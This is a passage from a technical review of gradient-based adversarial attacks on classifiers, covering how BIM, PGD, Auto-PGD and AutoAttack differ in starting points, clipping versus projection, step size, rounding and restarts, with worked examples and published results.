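*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) compared the two starts more broadly. It split known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks. In this scheme, BIM and PGD differ only in PGD's random start. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and 1,000 steps, the paper measured the change needed to bring accuracy below 1%. BIM needed 0.28 and PGD 0.29, so starting from the original input was marginally better in this test.

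They then tested whether attacks with a random start did better than the same attacks without one, under many conditions such as a particular dataset or loss. On networks without adversarial training, 83 comparisons were statistically significant, of which 51 favoured the random start and 32 the clean start. On adversarially trained networks, the clean start sometimes did better. It was better in 90% of paired comparisons on a malware dataset and in 65% on a network intrusion dataset.

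These counts include attacks under other norms, so they do not show whether PGD is better than BIM. Sheatsley and colleagues found the random start largely unsuitable under the L0 norm, which counts how many input values have changed. A random start changes nearly all of them, which uses up most of the limit before the first gradient step. Under the L-infinity norm, a random start does not change the permitted range of any pixel value, although the attack may have to move a value further to reach the far end of that range.

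That extra distance can make a comparison unfair even when both attacks use the same settings. He and colleagues gave BIM and PGD identical settings on 11 datasets of tabular data (records such as loan applications), with ten steps of ε/10 each. Those steps can just reach either edge of the ball from a clean start, but a value that starts at −ε/2 can get no further than +ε/2. A difference between the two attacks would therefore reflect both their starting points and PGD's inability to always reach the far edge.

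Recent papers don't appear to include a direct comparison of the two starts on current networks, with a step size and number of steps that suit both. In older results on one ordinary adversarially trained image classifier, the difference is a fraction of a percentage point, and which start gives the stronger attack varies between results.

An experiment by Mądry and colleagues may explain why the difference can be so small. For each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The peaks were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the straight line between them. If most peaks within reach are about equally high, a different start may lead the attack to a different adversarial image but will rarely change whether the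 attack succeeds.

However, their experiment compared random starts only with one another, and none of those 100,000 points were near the original input, where a clean start begins. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also repeats a warning that random starts with different pixel values can produce nearly identical model outputs, in which case the runs from them end with similar results. Tightly clustered losses therefore don't rule out a higher maximum that all of the runs missed.

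An evaluator can run the attack from both starts instead of choosing one. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) does something similar for 61 object detectors, attacking each with both BIM and PGD and rating it by its worst score. For a classifier, the evaluator can combine the runs by counting the attack as successful on an image if either run succeeds. This doubles the computation, but the random start may succeed on images where the gradient at the original input points in an unhelpful direction.

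## Keeping the change within the limit

Wherever the search starts, its steps can move a pixel value past the perturbation limit. BIM brings the value back by clipping, and PGD does so by projection. These operations are the same under the L-infinity norm but not under the L2 norm, although papers sometimes present them as a difference between the two attacks.

### Projection onto a box

Suppose that a step has taken the image to a point z outside the norm ball. Projection replaces z with the nearest permitted point v, the one that minimises the squared Euclidean distance

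(z₁ − v₁)² + (z₂ − v₂)² + … + (zₙ − vₙ)².

In a box, the permitted range of each vᵢ does not depend on the other pixel values, so an attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. Clipping does this by setting vᵢ to zᵢ if zᵢ is within the range, which makes the term zero, and otherwise to the nearest end of the range, which makes the term as small as possible.

For example, three pixel values start at 100 with ε = 8, and the attack's steps take them to 110, 97 and 91. Clipping gives 108, 97 and 92. The squared distance between these two points is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, and every other point in the box is farther from the unclipped values. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the same rule for the change δ, max(min(δᵢ, ε), −ε), and notes that it is called "clipping" in PGD. Replacing clipping with projection in BIM, or projection with clipping in PGD, therefore can't make the attack stronger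 or weaker.

The valid pixel values form a second box, with each value between 0 and 255. The intersection of the two boxes is also a box, in which pixel value i runs from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(255, xᵢ + ε). BIM's formula clips to this box in one operation, which Tao and colleagues identify as the projection onto the intersection.

A program can also clip to the norm ball and the pixel range separately, in either order. If the original value is 250 and ε = 8, the ball allows 242 to 258 and the pixel range allows 0 to 255. If the program clips to the ball first, a value of 260 becomes 258 and then 255. If it clips to the pixel range first, the value becomes 255 and the second clip doesn't change it. The original value lies in both ranges, so each clip can only move a value towards the original, and the second clip can't undo the first. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimization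 and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that both orders give the exact projection.

### The L2 norm

Under an L2 limit, all pixel values share one allowance, the length ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), so clipping them separately no longer works. If the change is too long, projection multiplies all of it by the same number:

δ → δ · ε/‖δ‖₂.

If the change can have a length of at most ε = 5, a change of (6, 8) is too long, with length 10, so projection halves it to (3, 4). Clipping each entry to 5 would give (5, 5), which has length 7.1 and still exceeds the limit.

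The gradient step also depends on the norm. Under the L-infinity norm, the sign step raises the linear approximation of the loss most. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) applies the same principle to the L2 norm, which gives the step α · g/‖g‖₂. This step keeps the proportions of the gradient g but always has length α, so a tiny gradient doesn't shrink it. The paper gives 0.5 as the standard L2 limit for pixel values from 0 to 1, or 127.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this allows a change of 2.3 per pixel value, but a single value could change by the full 127.5 if the others stayed the same.

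The names BIM and PGD are each used for attacks under both the L-infinity and L2 norms, and the software library Foolbox includes all four versions. Its default BIM takes ten steps of 0.2ε from the original image under either norm. Its default PGD starts at a random point and takes 40 steps of ε/30 under the L-infinity norm or 50 steps of ε/40 under the L2 norm.

### The pixel range under the L2 norm

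An L2 attack must also keep pixel values between 0 and 255. The simplest method is to rescale the change to fit the L2 limit and then clip the image to that range. Clipping only moves values towards their originals, so the change cannot grow longer and stays within the limit. But the result is generally not the nearest point that satisfies both constraints.

For example, two pixels might have values of 253 and 100, with ε = 10, and the attack's steps might have produced a change of (12, 16). The first value can rise by only 2 before it reaches 255.

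| Method | Resulting change | Length of the change | Distance from (12, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (2, 8) | 8.25 | 12.81 |
| Clip, then rescale | (1.24, 9.92) | 10 | 12.36 |
| Exact projection | (2, 9.80) | 10 | 11.77 |

Rescaling first gives (6, 8), and clipping then cuts the 6 to 2. The resulting change is smaller than the limit allows, even though the second pixel value could have moved further. Clipping first and then rescaling uses the whole limit and keeps the pixel values valid, because rescaling only shrinks each entry of the change. Liang and colleagues observed that this order comes much closer to the exact projection in practice, and AutoAttack uses it in its version of PGD.

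The exact projection is not much harder to compute. For each pixel value, it minimises (wᵢ − δᵢ)² + λδᵢ², where w is the change before projection, δ is the change after it, and λ is a penalty on length that is the same for all pixel values. The minimum is at wᵢ/(1 + λ), or at the nearest end of the pixel range if that value is not valid. So the attacker multiplies the whole change by one factor and then clips it. The factor is 1 if clipping alone makes the change short enough; otherwise, the attacker chooses it so that the length after clipping is exactly ε. In the example, a factor of 0.612 gives (7.35, 9.80), which clipping turns into (2, 9.80). *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) gives a fast analytic way to calculate such a factor, which replaces a slower binary search.

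An inexact projection can weaken an attack. Croce and Hein studied this under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. Earlier L1 versions of PGD projected onto the norm ball and then clipped to the valid pixel range. Croce and Hein prove that the result is never farther from the original image than the exact projection and is often closer, so the attack cannot reach some permitted images. The exact projection improved almost every attack they tested on two CIFAR-10 networks. The effect is probably smaller under the L2 norm, since they found that the pixel range matters most under the L1 norm, where they use a much larger limit of 12.

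### Steps too small to break the limit

I-FGSM's convention of α = ε/T makes clipping to the norm ball unnecessary, but only from a clean start. If a pixel value starts at a distance u from its original value, it can end as far away as

|u| + Tα.

If the attack starts from the clean input, the starting offset u is zero, and T steps of size α keep the change within the limit ε whenever Tα is at most ε. The steps can differ in size, as long as their sizes add up to no more than ε.

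A random start can use up the whole limit before the first step. Without clipping, steps larger than ε/T can exceed the limit even from a clean start. For example, five steps of 2 in one direction add up to 10, which would exceed a limit of 8. To use a random start without clipping, an attacker has to reserve part of the limit for it by drawing u between −r and r and setting α = (ε − r)/T. R+FGSM does this with a single gradient step.

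The guarantee also requires steps of known size. Tao and colleagues replace the sign with a scaling based on earlier gradients, which does not bound how far a pixel value moves, so their attack has to project the result back within the limit. Normalised L2 steps have a known length, so Dong and colleagues use α = ε/T under the L2 norm too. T steps of length ε/T cannot produce a change longer than ε.

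### Ten steps on one pixel value

Clipping also affects where a pixel value ends up inside the ball. Suppose ε = 8, the attack starts at the original value, and the gradient's sign is positive on seven of ten steps and negative on three. The table shows the final change when these ten signs occur in several different orders.

| Order of the steps | α = 0.8, no clipping | α = 2, clipping after every step | α = 2, clipping once at the end |
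|---|---|---|---|
| 3 down, 7 up | 3.2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 up, 3 down, 3 up | 3.2 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 up, 3 down, 1 up | 3.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 up, 3 down | 3.2 | 2 | 8 |

With α = 0.8, the upward steps add 5.6 and the downward steps subtract 2.4, so the value ends at 3.2 whatever order they come in. With α = 2 and the downward steps first, the value falls to −6 and then rises by 14 to 8. If the upward steps come first, it reaches 8 after four of them, clipping cancels the next three, and the downward steps bring it down to 2.

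Under the ε/T convention, each gradient has an equal say in the final position, including those from early in the run. I-FGSM therefore tends to leave values with mixed signs well inside the box. With α = 2 and clipping, recent gradients matter more. Four steps in one direction take a value from the centre to the limit, and eight take it from one limit to the other, whatever happened before. This usually helps, because later gradients come from images closer to the final one. It also means that a few reversals at the end can pull a value away from the limit. (In a real attack, a different step size would also change the later signs, because the attack would compute its gradients at different images.)

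PGD pushes most pixel values to the limit. Yang and colleagues measured the share at the limit on the ResNet-18 they used to compare starting points, with ε = 8/255 and a tuned step size. After one step, 31.7% of pixel values were at the limit and the network's accuracy was 65.51%. After three steps, 74.5% were at the limit and accuracy was 46.74%. After seven steps, 86.9% were at the limit and accuracy was 43.19%. PGD's images therefore end near the corners of the box, but about one value in eight still lies between the limits.

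### Clipping after every step or once at the end

The last column of the table comes from an attack that takes all its steps freely and clips only the final image. The order of the signs then has no effect, but the method has a serious flaw in practice because it can compute gradients at images outside the norm ball, which the attacker may not use. With ten steps of 2, a pixel value can be 18 away from its original value when the attack computes its last gradient, and clipping the change back to 8 may undo the progress made outside the ball.

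Yang and colleagues avoid this with raw gradient descent (RGD), an attack that keeps an unclipped running total of the steps. In each iteration, RGD clips a copy of the total and computes the gradient at the resulting image, which is within the limit. It then adds the new step to the unclipped total. After the last iteration, it clips the total to produce the output.

Keeping a running total of the unclipped steps matters most when steps differ in size, as they do when an attack follows the raw gradient. Suppose the limit is 8, and one step moves a pixel value by +20 and the next by −3. Clipping after every step gives a change of 8 and then 5, because it shrinks the large step but not the small one. With a running total, the sum goes to 20 and then 17, so the clipped output stays at 8.

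Yang and colleagues compared RGD with a version of PGD that also follows the raw gradient from a clean start but clips after every step. After seven steps, the ResNet-18 had 42.88% accuracy under RGD and 44.54% under raw-gradient PGD. RGD was the stronger attack in all 19 combinations of network and perturbation limit they tested, by 0.08 to 5.74 percentage points.

Ordinary PGD with sign steps was much closer to RGD, matching it in two of the 19 combinations and being weaker in the other 17 by at most 1.15 points. On the ResNet-18, RGD was slightly stronger even though it left 70.6% of pixel values at the limit and PGD left 86.9%. Pushing more values to the limit therefore does not in itself make an attack stronger.

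These results do not show that sign-based PGD would gain from an unclipped total, since RGD also uses a different step. Sign steps are all the same size, so clipping does not discard differences in gradient strength. An unclipped total can also react too slowly. After seven upward steps of 2, the total is 14, and three downward steps reduce it only to 8, so the output has not moved. If the gradient reversed because other pixel values had changed, clipping after every step would let the output change sooner.

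### Rounding to whole pixel values

An ordinary image file stores whole numbers, but most attacks compute with fractions. BIM with α = 1 produces only whole pixel values. The ε/T convention left the example value at 3.2, and a random start almost always gives fractions. In a typical PGD image, most values are at the limit, and these are whole if ε is whole on the 0 to 255 scale. Rounding then changes only the minority of values inside the box, by at most half a unit each.

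Rounding pixel values to whole numbers can push a change past the limit if ε is not a whole number. Liang and colleagues mention 0.03 as a common L-infinity limit for pixel values from 0 to 1, which is 7.65 on the 0 to 255 scale. A change of 7.65 would round to 8, which exceeds the limit. Rounding towards the original value gives a change of 7, which stays within it.

Rounding can also make the classifier label an adversarial example correctly again. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 open-source attack tools and found that rounding lowered the success rate of 14 of them, in one example from 100% to 10%. Their tests cover many kinds of attack, including some that search for the smallest possible change and so stop just past the point where the classifier errs.

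Rounding is less likely to undo an attack when the permitted change is large. Carlini and Wagner report in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that rounding rarely affects FGSM's success at ε = 0.1, which is 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Their own attack makes much smaller changes, so they round each image and, if necessary, repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. They count the attack as successful only if the rounded image still fools the classifier.

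## Choosing the step size and the number of steps

The step size α and the number of steps T determine how much of the norm ball the attack can search and how closely it follows the gradient. Both have to suit the perturbation limit. If the total distance αT is too small, the attack stops short of the edge of the ball, and if α is too large, it jumps past good adversarial examples inside.

### Maximum travel

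Each sign step moves a pixel value by α, so T steps can move it by at most αT, the maximum travel. From a clean start, both edges of a value's permitted range are ε away. The attack can reach them only if

αT ≥ ε.

With a random start, a value may begin at −ε and have to move by 2ε to reach the upper edge. The attack can therefore reach either edge from every starting point only if αT ≥ 2ε.

With less travel than that, some values still get there. Suppose that every step points towards the upper edge and that the starting change u is uniform between −ε and +ε. The distance to the edge is then ε − u, which is uniform between 0 and 2ε. The value reaches the edge if this distance is at most αT, which has probability

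αT / 2ε,

or 1 if αT exceeds 2ε. The table applies this formula to the published settings. It also shows how far values end from the edge on average, counting those that reach it as zero.

| Settings, from a random start | Maximum travel | Chance of reaching a chosen edge | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = ε/T | ε | 50% | 25% of ε |
| BIM's ten steps of 1, ε = 8 | 1.25ε | 62.5% | 14% of ε |
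| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, 40 steps | 1.33ε | 66.7% | 11% of ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training, 7 steps | 1.75ε | 87.5% | 1.6% of ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 test, 20 steps | 5ε | 100% | 0 |

The formula assumes that the pixel value is at least ε from both ends of the valid range. Most of each MNIST image is black, and a black pixel can only rise, so its permitted range runs from 0 to 0.3. The MNIST attack can cross that whole range because its maximum travel is 0.4. The same ratio of travel to ε limits attacks on colour photographs more. Foolbox's default L-infinity PGD also has a maximum travel of 1.33ε, so a third of mid-range pixel values cannot reach a chosen edge of their permitted range.

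Real gradients also change sign during a run, so an attack needs extra steps. With ε = 8 and a step size of 2, crossing the whole box takes eight steps, so a 20-step run leaves 12 for changes of direction.

### Steps that are too large

An attacker could meet the travel condition with a few very large steps. If α is 2ε or more, a single step moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to an edge of its allowed range. The search then visits only corners of the box and may jump back and forth between them.

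Suppose that ε = 8 and that changes δ₁ and δ₂ to two pixel values raise the loss by

0.14δ₁ + 0.08δ₂ − 0.05δ₁δ₂.

Raising either value alone raises the loss, but raising both by a lot lowers it. Within the box, the loss rises most at (8, −8), by 3.68. The table shows sign steps of four sizes, starting from the original image.

| Step size | Path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 1), (4, 0), … | Reaches (8, −8) after 12 steps |
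| 2 | (2, 2), (4, 0), (6, −2), … | Reaches (8, −8) after 6 steps |
| 4 | (4, 4), (0, 0), (4, 4), … | Repeats forever; the loss never rises by more than 0.08 |
| 16 | (8, 8), (−8, −8), (8, 8), … | Repeats forever; the loss is always below its original value |

At the original image, both gradient entries are positive, so the first step raises both values. With steps of 1 or 2, the attack recomputes the gradient soon enough to start lowering the second value. With steps of 4, the first step raises both values too far. Both gradient entries are then negative, so the second step returns to the original image, and further steps repeat the cycle.

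Large steps sometimes work. In the three-pixel example from the first section, two steps of size 16 reach the best corner, which took ten steps of size 1 to reach. The large steps work because the first two gradient entries keep their signs and only the third has to reverse.

### What small steps cost

Small steps avoid these cycles, but the attacker needs more of them to cover the same distance. T must be at least 2ε/α for the attack to be able to cross the whole box from any starting point. With ε = 8, this minimum is 8 steps for α = 2, 16 steps for α = 1 and 160 steps for α = 0.1.

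If the attacker reduces α without increasing T, the search stops early. In the two-pixel example, BIM's ten steps of size 1 end at (8, −6), where the loss has risen by 3.04 instead of 3.68.

Each step requires one gradient computation per image. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, FGSM takes 10,000 gradient computations, 20-step PGD takes 200,000, and a 160-step attack takes 1.6 million. The extra computation is more of a burden in adversarial training, where a seven-step attack multiplies the usual amount of computation by about eight.

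### Early measurements on image classifiers

In their 2016 comparison of BIM and FGSM on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues also tested larger perturbation limits, up to 128. BIM stopped improving at a limit of about 48. Accuracy under FGSM slowly fell to almost zero at 128, which they attribute to noise so strong that even people cannot recognise the picture.

Kurakin and colleagues do not explain why BIM stopped improving, but its step rule may have contributed, because it leaves proportionally much less room for changes of direction at large limits. At ε = 128, the rule gives 132 steps of size 1, so a pixel value can take only two steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge. At ε = 8, it can take one wrong step out of ten. Their experiments used a step size of 1 throughout, so the results cannot confirm this explanation.

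Mądry and colleagues varied the number of steps on CIFAR-10 while keeping α = 2 and ε = 8. They tested networks of two sizes, each with several kinds of training:

| Network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, trained on PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Small, trained on PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Large, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
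| Large, trained on FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the two PGD-trained networks, going from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by 4.2 and 3.4 percentage points. The limited distance that seven steps can cover probably explains little of this drop, since a pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step ends, on average, only 1.6% of ε short of the perturbation limit. The extra steps more likely helped the attack by letting pixel values change direction as the rest of the image changed.

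Seven steps were enough to bring the ordinary network's accuracy close to zero. The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, yet seven steps fooled it on every image. The number of steps therefore matters most when a network has learned to resist a shorter attack.

Adding steps helps the attack less as the number of steps grows. On the first section's adversarially trained 2026 baseline, going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy only half as much as then switching to AutoAttack did.

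### A step-size comparison under two names

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) compared two attacks they called PGD and BIM. They were studying whether batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, makes classifiers easier to fool. Both attacks took 20 steps with the same perturbation limit. A network without batch normalisation classified photographs of house numbers with 31.3% accuracy under BIM and 27.1% under PGD.

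The published code turns off PGD's random start, so the random start doesn't explain PGD's advantage. The stated difference is the step size, which was ε/20 for BIM and ε/10 for PGD. Over 20 steps, BIM could move a pixel value by at most ε, so a single step in the wrong direction would leave it short of the edge. PGD could move it by up to 2ε, so a value could take five wrong steps before 15 right ones and still reach the edge. PGD's advantage is what the travel condition predicts, though other details may also have differed, because Galloway and colleagues used their own program for BIM and a software library for PGD.

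They also ran a test that kept the maximum travel the same. On a deeper network for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 28.9% with 20 steps of ε/10 and 28.5% with 40 steps of ε/20. The difference of 0.4 percentage points had an uncertainty of 0.5, so taking twice as many steps of half the size doubled the computation for no measurable gain. The two tests used different networks and datasets, but together they suggest that BIM's problem was too little travel rather than steps that were too coarse or too fine.

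The weaker attack did not change the study's conclusion. With batch normalisation, the house-number network was about 15% accurate under BIM and 10% under PGD. Galloway and colleagues reported that batch normalisation reduced accuracy by about 17 percentage points under either attack. An attack with poorly chosen settings can therefore overstate the robustness of two models while preserving the difference between them, although this may not hold for other models.

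### Step sizes for attacks on image detectors

More recently, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, varied the step size and the number of steps separately when attacking detectors of AI-generated images. They computed each attack on six detectors at once and tested it on a seventh. The best settings for this kind of transfer attack could differ from those for a white-box attack.

They used 1,000 images, three step sizes, runs of 10, 20 or 30 steps, and three random starts per combination. Their measure of success is the relative fall in AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one. For ten steps, they report these averages over the seven detectors, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

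| Perturbation limit | Step size α | α as a share of ε | Maximum travel | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 3.2ε | 64.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 9.6ε | 57.6% |
| 8/255 | 0.05 | 1.59 | 15.9ε | 40.1% |
| 16/255 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.6ε | 69.8% |
| 16/255 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 4.8ε | 78.7% |
| 16/255 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 8.0ε | 73.2% |
| 32/255 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 2.4ε | 86.8% |
| 32/255 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 4.0ε | 87.5% |

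At the smallest limit, where all three settings have more than enough travel, success falls as the step size grows. At 16/255, the smallest step is the least successful of the three, and it is the only setting in the table whose maximum travel is below 2ε. The most successful setting at each limit has a step size between about a third and a half of ε, although 0.24ε is less than a point behind at the largest limit. A fixed α of 0.01 would go from the best of the three choices at one limit to the worst at the next.

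The number of steps mattered less. With the step sizes that Eddoubi and colleagues selected, going from 10 to 30 steps tripled the computation but changed success by at most 4.6 points. They kept 10 steps for their dataset, partly because adversarial examples from longer runs tend to transfer less well to other models.

### A test in which PGD was weaker than FGSM

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked small neural networks that detect phishing links and network intrusions, and found that ten-step PGD did less damage than FGSM. This seems to contradict everything above. To find out why PGD did less damage, they repeated the test with five step sizes.

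Their inputs are tables of features, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. They measured accuracy at ten perturbation limits, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.30, and averaged it over that range. A higher average means a weaker attack. On the network intrusion data, FGSM's average was 0.713. The third column counts how many of the nine nonzero limits PGD can reach from a clean start:

| PGD step size, 10 steps | Maximum travel | Limits within reach | Average accuracy |
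|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |

Maximum travel explains the pattern well. The default step size was 0.01, so at the largest limit PGD could change a feature by at most 0.10, while FGSM changed it by 0.30. PGD becomes stronger than FGSM at a step size of 0.05, the first in the table that gives enough travel for every limit. Doubling the step size to 0.10 makes little difference. These are single runs, but the average falls with every increase in step size.

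Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, so the attack falls short of the edge at large limits such as 0.30, not at small ones such as 0.033. Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently. They argue that at 0.033 the steps add up to more than the limit, and clipping after each step then keeps the attack from reaching the edge, while at 0.30 the steps fit within the ball and PGD recovers its full strength. But clipping places a value that has gone too far exactly on the edge, so it cannot keep the attack away from it.

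Their own measurements also count against the explanation. A step size of 0.10 gave the strongest attack, even though it exceeds the first two nonzero limits in a single step and would cause the most clipping.

They conclude that the effect is specific to rescaled tabular data and recommend setting α = ε/T separately for each limit. The arithmetic doesn't depend on rescaling, though, so it also applies to images. With their recommended step size, PGD can reach the limit from a clean start only if no step goes in the wrong direction. For a limit of 0.30 and ten steps, α would be 0.03. Using 0.06 instead would double the total distance PGD can travel with no extra computation.

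### Auto-PGD: adjusting the step size during the run

Choosing α by hand requires a new choice for every limit and perhaps for every model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed Auto-PGD, which starts with very large steps and halves them when progress slows. The user sets only the number of steps. The attack works as follows:

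1. Set the step size to 2ε and take one ordinary PGD step.
2. At each later step, compute where an ordinary PGD step would lead. Move 75% of the way there, add 25% of the previous move, and project the result onto the permitted set. The second part is momentum, which keeps some of the earlier direction.
3. Store the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
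5. After halving, continue from the stored image instead of the current one.
6. At the end, return the stored image.

For a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first period gives the attack time to explore the box with large steps, and the shorter later periods let it refine the best point it has found. With ε = 8, the step size starts at 16. If the attack halves it at every checkpoint, the step size falls to 2 after step 57 and to 0.125 after step 93.

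In the two-pixel example, if we ignore momentum, steps of 16 jump between two corners and raise the loss only half the time, so the attack halves the step size at the first checkpoint. Steps of 8 and 4 also cycle, so the attack halves the step size twice more. It then continues from (4, 4), the best point so far, and reaches the best corner in six steps of 2.

The schedule also depends on the total number of steps. Croce and Hein found that when the attack has more steps, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher, because the attack explores for longer. Stopping a 100-step run after 50 steps therefore gives a different result from a 50-step attack, as it does under the ε/T convention.

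*Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each pixel value its own step size. It divides each gradient entry by a running average of its past size, and also reduces the step in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number. If a gradient entry stays constant, the first three steps are about α, 0.71α and 0.58α, and ten steps add up to about 5α instead of 10α. An attacker who kept α = ε/T with T = 10 would therefore get only halfway to the perturbation limit. Unlike Auto-PGD, this method shrinks the steps on a fixed schedule, even while the loss is still rising quickly.

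### How much Auto-PGD gains

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They gave PGD the same momentum and ran it for 1,000 steps with each of seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. PGD's loss levelled off below Auto-PGD's with every step size, so more steps could not make up for the fixed step size.

They then compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. When all attacks maximised the cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the models on which it lost had gradient masking, and the extreme step size of 2ε worked best on those.

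The fixed-step version that most often gave the lowest accuracy was PGD with momentum and α = ε/4, the same ratio that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The table compares its average robust accuracy over the 43 models with Auto-PGD's, for three objectives:

| Objective | PGD with momentum, α = ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Score difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
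| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Auto-PGD lowered the average by 0.84 to 1.94 percentage points. Replacing the cross-entropy with the score difference lowered it by more than four points, even with a fixed step size. An evaluator who already uses a reasonable step size may therefore gain more from a second objective than from a better schedule. But these are averages, and a fixed step size can do much worse on a particular model.

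The third objective, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the score difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so a defender cannot weaken the attack just by rescaling the scores. Croce and Hein give the example of a CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. A 100-step PGD attack on this model was ineffective, and no choice of α or T could have fixed that. The attack became effective once they divided the model's scores by a constant, which does not change any of its predictions.

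### AutoAttack and current practice

Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD with two existing attacks to make AutoAttack, which has four parts:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a white-box attack of a different kind, also with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes.

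AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD parts alone can take 1,000 gradient computations per image, 50 times as many as one run of 20-step PGD. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences rather than as the strongest possible attack.

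Papers from 2025 and 2026 use both adaptive and fixed steps. The two CIFAR-10 studies from 2026 in the first section both report accuracy under AutoAttack, and one also reports PGD with 20 and 100 steps. Eddoubi and colleagues include 72,000 Auto-PGD images in their dataset, but ran their main experiments on images from fixed-step PGD. Rajhans and Khawarev describe AutoAttack as a standardised test, but used fixed-step PGD on their neural networks. Auto-PGD would have let their attack travel far enough, because its first step is always 2ε and so grows with the perturbation limit.

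## Repeating the attack from several random starts

If the model is deterministic, a second run of BIM with the same settings repeats the first. PGD's random start gives each run a different path, so an evaluator can run it several times and keep the best result for each image. In papers, "20 restarts" usually means 20 runs in total, including the first.

### The worst case for each image

Suppose that an evaluator attacks four images three times each:

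| Image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Survives all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Error | Error | Error | No |
| B | Error | Correct | Correct | No |
| C | Correct | Error | Correct | No |
| D | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |

The model's accuracy is 50%, 50% and 75% in the three runs, an average of 58%. But only image D is classified correctly in every run, so the worst-case accuracy is 25%, which is still a valid upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The average only estimates the model's accuracy under a single run, and averaging over more runs makes that estimate more precise without making the attack stronger.

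Some papers report the average over several runs and use restarts as a check. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs of image model and averages the attack's success rate over several runs. Rerunning PGD with three random starts per input raised the success rate but led to the same conclusion about the two designs.

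Another option is to report the worst complete run, which would be 50% in the example. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), a study of agents that find routes across a grid, reports the lowest of five success rates, each from 30 episodes. That rate was 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with one start. Taking the worst start separately for each episode would give an equal or lower rate.

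### How much restarts can add

If one random start succeeds on an image with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of R independent starts fail with probability (1 − p)^R, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^R.

In the earlier one-pixel example, where the valley lay to the left of the original value, p was 0.375. Five starts succeed with probability 1 − 0.625⁵, or about 90%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of p:

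| One start | 5 starts | 20 starts | 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 37.5% | 90.5% | 99.99% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Restarts add little when p, the probability that a single run succeeds, is close to 1, because the first run has usually succeeded already. They also add little when p is close to 0, because the later runs nearly always fail too. Five starts improve most on a single start when p is about one third.

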